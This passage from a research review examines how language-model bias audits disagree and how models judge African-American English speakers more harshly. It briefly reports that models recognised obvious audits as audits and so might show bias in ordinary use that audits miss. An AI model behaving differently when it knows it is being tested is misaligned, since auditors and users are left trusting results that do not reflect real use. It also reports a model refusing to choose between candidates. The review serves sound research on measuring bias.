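The choice of measure matters in practice because different tests of bias don't give similar answers, Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026) report in *Bias Audits Detect Bias but Disagree on Ranking*. They rebuilt ten tests, nine from their published designs and one from scratch, and ran them on ten frontier models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4. All the tests concerned gender and occupations, with 268 items in total, but their formats differed. In some, the model answered direct questions, while in others it wrote a description of a person or had to choose between two equally qualified candidates.

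Eight of the ten tests detected bias. The other two used such direct questions about stereotypes that the models nearly always gave a neutral answer. But the eight tests produced conflicting rankings of which models were the most biased. The researchers measured agreement with Kendall's $W$, which runs from 0 for no agreement to 1 for identical rankings, and got 0.07. Random rankings would agree at least that well 83% of the time.

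Even the direction of the bias depended on the format. The models leaned towards male stereotypes when they described people freely, but mostly favoured women when they had to pick a candidate. In a repeat of the study on social class, the models chose the working-class candidate over the elite one in 273 of 278 hiring decisions.

Guey and colleagues conclude that the tests probably measure different things. The main alternative explanation is noise, since each test had only 12 to 40 items and new items might have produced a different ranking of the models. To tell these explanations apart, they added six weaker models, because larger differences between models should be easier to detect. Several tests became more reliable, but agreement between tests stayed at chance level.

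This is weaker evidence than it looks, because most of the tests remained unreliable. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the reliability of one test rose from 0.39 to 0.71, but two others only reached 0.22 and 0.13. Even if those two measured exactly the same thing, their expected correlation would be at most about $\sqrt{0.22 \times 0.13} \approx 0.17$. Because of this noise, the tests could agree more than their correlations show. The split in direction is better evidence, since random noise would not shift free descriptions one way and forced choices the other.

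The disagreement undermines the practice of buying the model with the best score on one test and calling it the least biased. It doesn't mean that the tests are useless or that the models are all equally biased. The main comparison covered nine models (the researchers left out Claude Sonnet 4 because it refused to choose between candidates), so the study could only have detected fairly strong agreement. The employer in the résumé example would learn more from the hiring test than from the free descriptions, but only if the test resembles the way the software will be used.

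Other audits of high-stakes decisions support this. *FairFund-Bench* (2026) collects earlier audits and finds that their results conflict, sometimes even for the same model. An earlier benchmark on charitable aid had found that models favoured minority applicants when rating them one at a time but penalised some of them when ranking them side by side. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) tested five models in hiring, lending and medical triage, sending 40,726 requests with applications that differed only in the applicant's name. They found the same advantage in ratings at about half the size, and for hiring they could rule out a ranking penalty as large as the earlier one.

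They also found that models favoured the first candidate in a list, and that this effect was as large as any demographic effect they measured. An auditor who compares candidates side by side therefore has to vary their order, or she may mistake this effect for a preference for a group. The models also almost always recognised an obvious audit as an audit, so they might show bias in ordinary use even if the audit finds none.

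A study can deal with this by building the variation into its design. *Can AI Judge You?* (2026), an audit of hiring systems, tests the same qualifications in six decision formats. It measures a model's associations between groups and occupations separately from the effects on scores and shortlists, so that a finding about one is not mistaken for a finding about the other.

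## How to study language in use with the people affected

Researchers can only measure harms that they have thought of. Blodgett and colleagues worry that people in NLP think mostly of harms that existing techniques handle well. Two of their recommendations are that researchers also look to the scholarship on language and society and to the people whom a system affects.

### How beliefs about language become beliefs about people

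Sociolinguists study language ideologies, which are shared beliefs about which ways of speaking or writing are correct, normal or inferior. Such beliefs often carry over to the speakers, so someone who finds a dialect sloppy may also assume that the people who use it are uneducated. *Language (Technology) is Power* gives the example of colonialism, in which Europeans justified violence against non-white peoples partly by portraying their languages as deficient. In her doctoral dissertation, *Sociolinguistically Driven Approaches for Just Natural Language Processing*, Blodgett (2021) describes a present-day version, in which blaming poverty on a failure to learn "proper" English makes inequality look like the speakers' own fault.

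Labels can convey rank, so people also fight over who gets to choose them. For instance, some white speakers insisted on keeping offensive place names even though Indigenous speakers objected.

Blodgett and colleagues want research on bias to center on how social hierarchies, language ideologies and NLP systems produce one another. The influence could be circular. Suppose developers regard standard English as ordinary English and train a grammar checker on it. The checker marks features of other dialects as mistakes. Some users stop writing those features, others conclude that their dialect is wrong, and the next team of developers finds even less writing in these dialects in the text it collects. This can happen even if nobody involved dislikes the speakers. NLP researchers already call such writing "noisy text" and try to "normalise" it, and Blodgett and colleagues ask whether "good" language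 might just mean language that existing systems handle easily.

No single study can answer so broad a question, but one can break it down by the decisions that go into a system.

| Decision | What to ask | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Task definition | Whose language counts, and who is the system for? | A program that identifies languages has to treat AAE either as English or as something else. Blodgett found that such programs wrongly labelled AAE tweets "not English" more often than other tweets. |
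| Data | Whose language did the developers collect? | In a widely used collection of grammatically analysed text, the Norwegian part was 1.78 times as large as the Hindi part, though Hindi had over 70 times as many speakers. |
| Annotation | Who labelled the text, and what did they know about the dialect? | Someone who doesn't know AAE may take a friendly tweet for an insult. |
| Evaluation | On whose text did the developers measure accuracy, and did they ask any users? | If 2% of the test tweets are in AAE, a system that gets all of them wrong can still score 98%. |

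### What earlier work on African-American English left out

Blodgett and colleagues apply their recommendations to research about African-American English (AAE). Four earlier papers, two of them by Blodgett and her co-authors, had shown that several basic tools work less well on AAE. These included taggers, which label words as nouns, verbs and so on, and parsers, which identify how the words of a sentence fit together. The survey's opening example about toxicity detectors came from two other papers, published in 2019.

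The four papers on basic tools report only the gap in performance. The two on toxicity also explain that the gap matters because readers may think worse of AAE, platforms may remove more of its speakers' posts, and speakers may have to change how they write. Although this is a fair statement of harm, Blodgett and colleagues criticise all six papers because none of them draws on research about AAE and racial hierarchy. In their view, the researchers treated AAE as just another difficult kind of text and overlooked the people who speak it.

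AAE has its own grammar. In "I be tired", for example, "be" marks something that happens regularly. But many people still regard AAE as bad English and its speakers as lacking something, a view scholars call the deficit perspective. This view harms speakers at school, in court and when they look for housing. *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions* (Abdullah and Orji, 2026) describes an experiment in which one person phoned the same landlords in three dialects. In mostly white areas, the caller got fewer appointments when using AAE or Chicano English than when using standard English.

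This history affects how serious a false alarm is. A toxicity filter might misread gamers' slang as often as AAE, but gamers don't also get turned down for flats because of how they talk. The history also affects the remedy. An engineer concerned only with accuracy could translate AAE into standard English before processing it. That may improve accuracy, but it treats the dialect as a fault to remove. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) criticises such translation for erasing the dialect, and cites research in which Black users found a model's corrections hurtful and wanted to choose when it uses AAE.

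Blodgett and colleagues repeat a story from Ruha Benjamin's book *Race After Technology*. An Apple employee who worked on speech recognition for Australian, Singaporean and Indian English asked his boss about African-American English (AAE), and the boss replied that Apple's products were for "the premium market". The story illustrates how a choice about whom to serve can settle which dialects a system handles before anyone collects data, though one second-hand anecdote can't show how Apple makes decisions. Blodgett and colleagues add that AAE speakers are rarely "premium" customers because of policies that kept Black Americans from building wealth.

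### What dialect alone does to a model's judgement

If language models have absorbed the deficit perspective, they should judge AAE speakers more harshly even when they know nothing else about them. Sociolinguists test people for this with the matched-guise technique, in which listeners hear recordings in two dialects and rate the speakers. Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality*, adapted it to language models. They put a tweet into a sentence such as "A person who says '…' tends to be" and recorded how probable the model found each possible next word, such as "lazy" or "intelligent". For 2,019 AAE tweets they had translations into standard English, so they could compare two versions of the same message. With $n$ pairs, one can score how strongly a word $x$ goes with AAE as

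$$q(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\frac{p(x \mid \text{tweet } i \text{ in AAE})}{p(x \mid \text{tweet } i \text{ in standard English})}$$

A positive score means that the dialect makes the word more likely. The prompts never mentioned race.

The researchers tested twelve versions of five models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4, and found:

- **Jobs.** The models linked AAE least with jobs such as psychologist, professor and economist, and most with jobs such as cook, soldier and guard. The more strongly a job went with AAE, the lower its prestige tended to be, though this link explained only about 19% of the variation in prestige.
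- **Verdicts.** In trials where the defendant's statement was the only evidence, the models convicted 68.7% of the time when it was in AAE and 62.1% when it was in standard English.
- **Sentences.** For defendants who had committed first-degree murder, the models chose death over life 27.7% of the time for AAE and 22.8% for standard English.

A forced choice with no facts about the case doesn't show how often a model would recommend execution in a realistic one, but dialect alone shifted the choice. When the researchers asked about African Americans openly, the top five adjectives from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were all favourable, including "brilliant". An audit limited to text about Black people would therefore have missed how these models judge text written by them.

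Those models date from 2019 to 2023. In *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, Törnberg (2026) tested 19 newer ones, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, with yes-or-no questions about 35 short texts in both dialects. All 19 rated the AAE versions as less professional and their writers as less hireable. On average, the share of "yes" answers on hireability was about 30 percentage points lower for the AAE versions. In a separate experiment, all 19 rated people with Black names as slightly *more* hireable than people with white names, by about 3 points on average. Törnberg suggests that developers corrected the kind of bias that auditors can most easily check. Kalluri had made a similar complaint about the older models in Stanford HAI's *Covert Racism in AI*, saying companies were "playing whack-a-mole".

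The "professional" ratings are ambiguous because many people use the word to mean "in standard English", and a model's ratings may reflect that convention. This explains the hireability ratings less well. The exact size of the gap is also uncertain, because Törnberg built the AAE texts from a list of documented features instead of collecting them from speakers. Packing many features into a text could exaggerate the gap, since Hofmann and colleagues found stronger stereotypes where the features were denser. But *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* cites evidence that synthetic AAE understates the effects of the real dialect.

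In *Analysis Of Linguistic Stereotypes in Single and Multi-Agent Generative AI Architectures* (2026), Ullasci, Rondina and colleagues repeated part of the jobs test on a small scale. Asked to choose between janitor and software engineer, Claude Haiku 4.5 picked janitor for 14 of 15 AAE sentences and 8 of 15 standard ones, while two other models showed little or no difference. But some of the sentence pairs differ in more than dialect. For example, "I am exhausted" became "I be tired as hell", and the mild swearing may have influenced the choice.

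Törnberg did not repeat the courtroom experiments, and neither did Ullasci and colleagues, so the figures on death sentences apply only to the older models. The contrast between open and hidden prejudice is also less certain than the dialect effect. In *Aligning to What?* (2025), which used the same method, every model's output was unfavourable to African Americans even when the prompt named them.

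### What speakers say, and who decides

Experiments on models don't show what people do when a system fails them. The survey's third recommendation is therefore to start from the experience of affected communities and to question who holds the power to decide. Blodgett and colleagues object that the usual remedies, such as new data or a better model, take for granted that the system should exist and leave every decision to technologists. If an employer screens job applicants with a language model, researchers who follow this advice would ask applicants whether they know about the software, how its failures affect them and whether they can resist it. They would also ask who chose to use the software and whether it should be used at all.

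Cunningham, Blodgett and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Impacts of Language Technologies’ Performance Disparities*, took up part of this programme. The team, which included three of the survey's four authors, interviewed 19 AAE speakers in 2021. Most of them talked about voice assistants and other speech recognition, which the survey had left out. They described several kinds of extra work:

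- correcting the output, as when a researcher who interviews Black patients has to repair automatic transcripts by hand;
- switching to standard English, which one participant described as making your voice "more white sounding";
- asking others for help, as one person did by letting a daughter talk to the Google Home;
- typing instead of speaking.

Some participants no longer wanted to use the technology. Participants also felt it treated their language as illegitimate. One asked why Grammarly, a writing assistant, treated African American English as a typo.

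An ordinary accuracy test doesn't measure the effort speakers make to be understood, and can even hide it. If speakers switch to standard English before they talk to a device, the device makes fewer errors. Cunningham and colleagues suggest counting how often users correct the output, give up and type, or switch dialect.

The interviews also show why developers can't guess what speakers want. One participant loved automatic corrections in work emails but had turned them off for text messages. Chatbots raise a similar question. *Evaluating Large Language Models on conversational African American English* (2026) reports that a Gemini Flash model used fewer AAE features when it reasoned before answering. Counting features can't determine whether that is a loss, because it depends on whether the person wanted a machine to answer in AAE.

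Nineteen interviews can reveal what kinds of harm occur but not how common they are. The team recruited partly through a large technology company's internal message boards, so some participants may have been more comfortable with technology than most speakers.

### Why "incomplete" does not mean "useless"

Blodgett and colleagues end the case study with their boldest claim, that techniques for measuring or reducing bias will "necessarily be incomplete unless they interrogate and dismantle these structural conditions". The conditions they mean are racial hierarchy, the beliefs about language that support it, and the power that technologists hold over the communities concerned.

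A 2019 toxicity paper by Maarten Sap and co-authors is a good test of this claim. They asked people to label whether tweets were offensive, and told some of them beforehand about possible differences in dialect. According to *Language (Technology) is Power*, those people were significantly less likely to label tweets with AAE features as offensive. The change required only extra information for the annotators and dismantled nothing, but a filter trained on the new labels would probably flag fewer harmless tweets.

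The result doesn't refute the claim as written. Better instructions for annotators don't change who runs the platform, whether users can appeal or what employers think of AAE. But if this is all that "incomplete" means, the claim is modest. No labelling scheme could end a racial hierarchy, and an incomplete technique can still keep people's posts online. Showing that technical fixes are useless or harmful would require evidence that they make deeper change less likely, for instance because a platform cites its improved filter as a reason not to consult anyone. Blodgett and colleagues cite scholars who argue that such fixes preserve existing power relations, but they don't test this. Sap's experiment also supports their first recommendation, because knowledge about dialect changed the labels.

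The same remedy may not work on language models. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) had three models rate pairs of tweets on twelve traits, such as intelligence and rudeness. The tweets in each pair had the same meaning but were in different dialects. The gap in ratings between the dialects grew when a model rated both tweets together, as it might when ranking candidates. Telling the models which tweet was in AAE widened the side-by-side gap in two of the three.

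The team then trained one model to give AAE tweets the same ratings it had given their standard English versions. When the model rated tweets one at a time, the gap shrank for half of the traits. When it rated them side by side, the gap shrank for four traits and grew for eight. Ullasci and colleagues had more success when they had one model criticise an answer and another revise it, which reduced bias in all three of their models. However, they used only 15 sentence pairs and had a separate model grade the bias. Technical fixes can help, but each needs testing in the setting where people will use it.

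The people Cunningham and colleagues interviewed often asked for fixes that "Language (Technology) is Power" questions, such as more data from Black speakers. One declined to call the technology racist and blamed its failures on ignorance. Another thought the presence of Black developers was not enough, and asked whether they would feel comfortable speaking up. Researchers who start from a community's experience have to take such answers seriously, even when they are less radical than the theory.

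### The costs and limits of participation

A practical objection is that developers cannot consult everyone their system affects. A model that writes up a doctor's notes, for example, affects patients, their families, insurers and hospital managers. Ziems, Zhao and colleagues (2026) admit in *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* that listing everyone can seem intractable. They say developers should identify the most important groups early, paying attention to who is likely to be harmed and who has little say in the design. This makes the task manageable, but developers still choose whom to consult, so the imbalance of power that Blodgett and colleagues wanted to question remains.

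Taking part can also burden people. Cunningham and colleagues paid each participant $30 for an interview of 45 to 60 minutes, and acknowledged that their questions might have made people feel more excluded. In her dissertation, Blodgett warns that collecting data on race to find AAE speakers can add to the surveillance that minorities have long endured. Many projects also let minority speakers label data but not make decisions, and require degrees or computing power they may lack. She points to a better model in a project on more than 30 African languages, whose organisers found ways around such obstacles. Even then, consulting communities can make a system that shouldn't exist seem legitimate, so she wants them to be able to refuse it.

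Deciding who counts as a speaker of AAE is also hard, because no clear line separates it from other English, and much of the standard list of its features comes from early studies of young, urban, working-class men. Blodgett notes that some people find the label racist because it suggests that Black Americans don't speak normal English, while there is no matching term for "white English". The measured gap depends on which texts researchers count as AAE, so they should report how they chose them. Synthetic text avoids the problem of finding speakers, but it also lets researchers study a community without talking to its members.

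The case study and most of the evidence come from the United States. The survey's guiding question applies in any country, but the answers may differ. Abdullah and Orji tested ten models on judgements about tenants, neighbours and roommates, covering two Nigerian varieties as well as AAE and standard American English. Compared with standard American English, the models linked AAE and Nigerian Pidgin more strongly with negative adjectives, and Nigerian Standard English less strongly. Both Nigerian varieties are associated with the same nationality, so the difference suggests that a variety's prestige matters separately from nationality.

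The effects were small, only modestly larger than when the researchers swapped trivial details such as a liking for red or blue. For Pidgin, the models also raised the probability of positive adjectives, and of opposites such as "loud" and "quiet", so unfamiliar text may explain part of the result. A language model wrote the Nigerian sentences, and two native speakers checked them. The adjectives came from research on housing discrimination, mostly in North America. To follow the third recommendation, researchers would first ask Nigerians what landlords and neighbours assume about them when they speak Pidgin.
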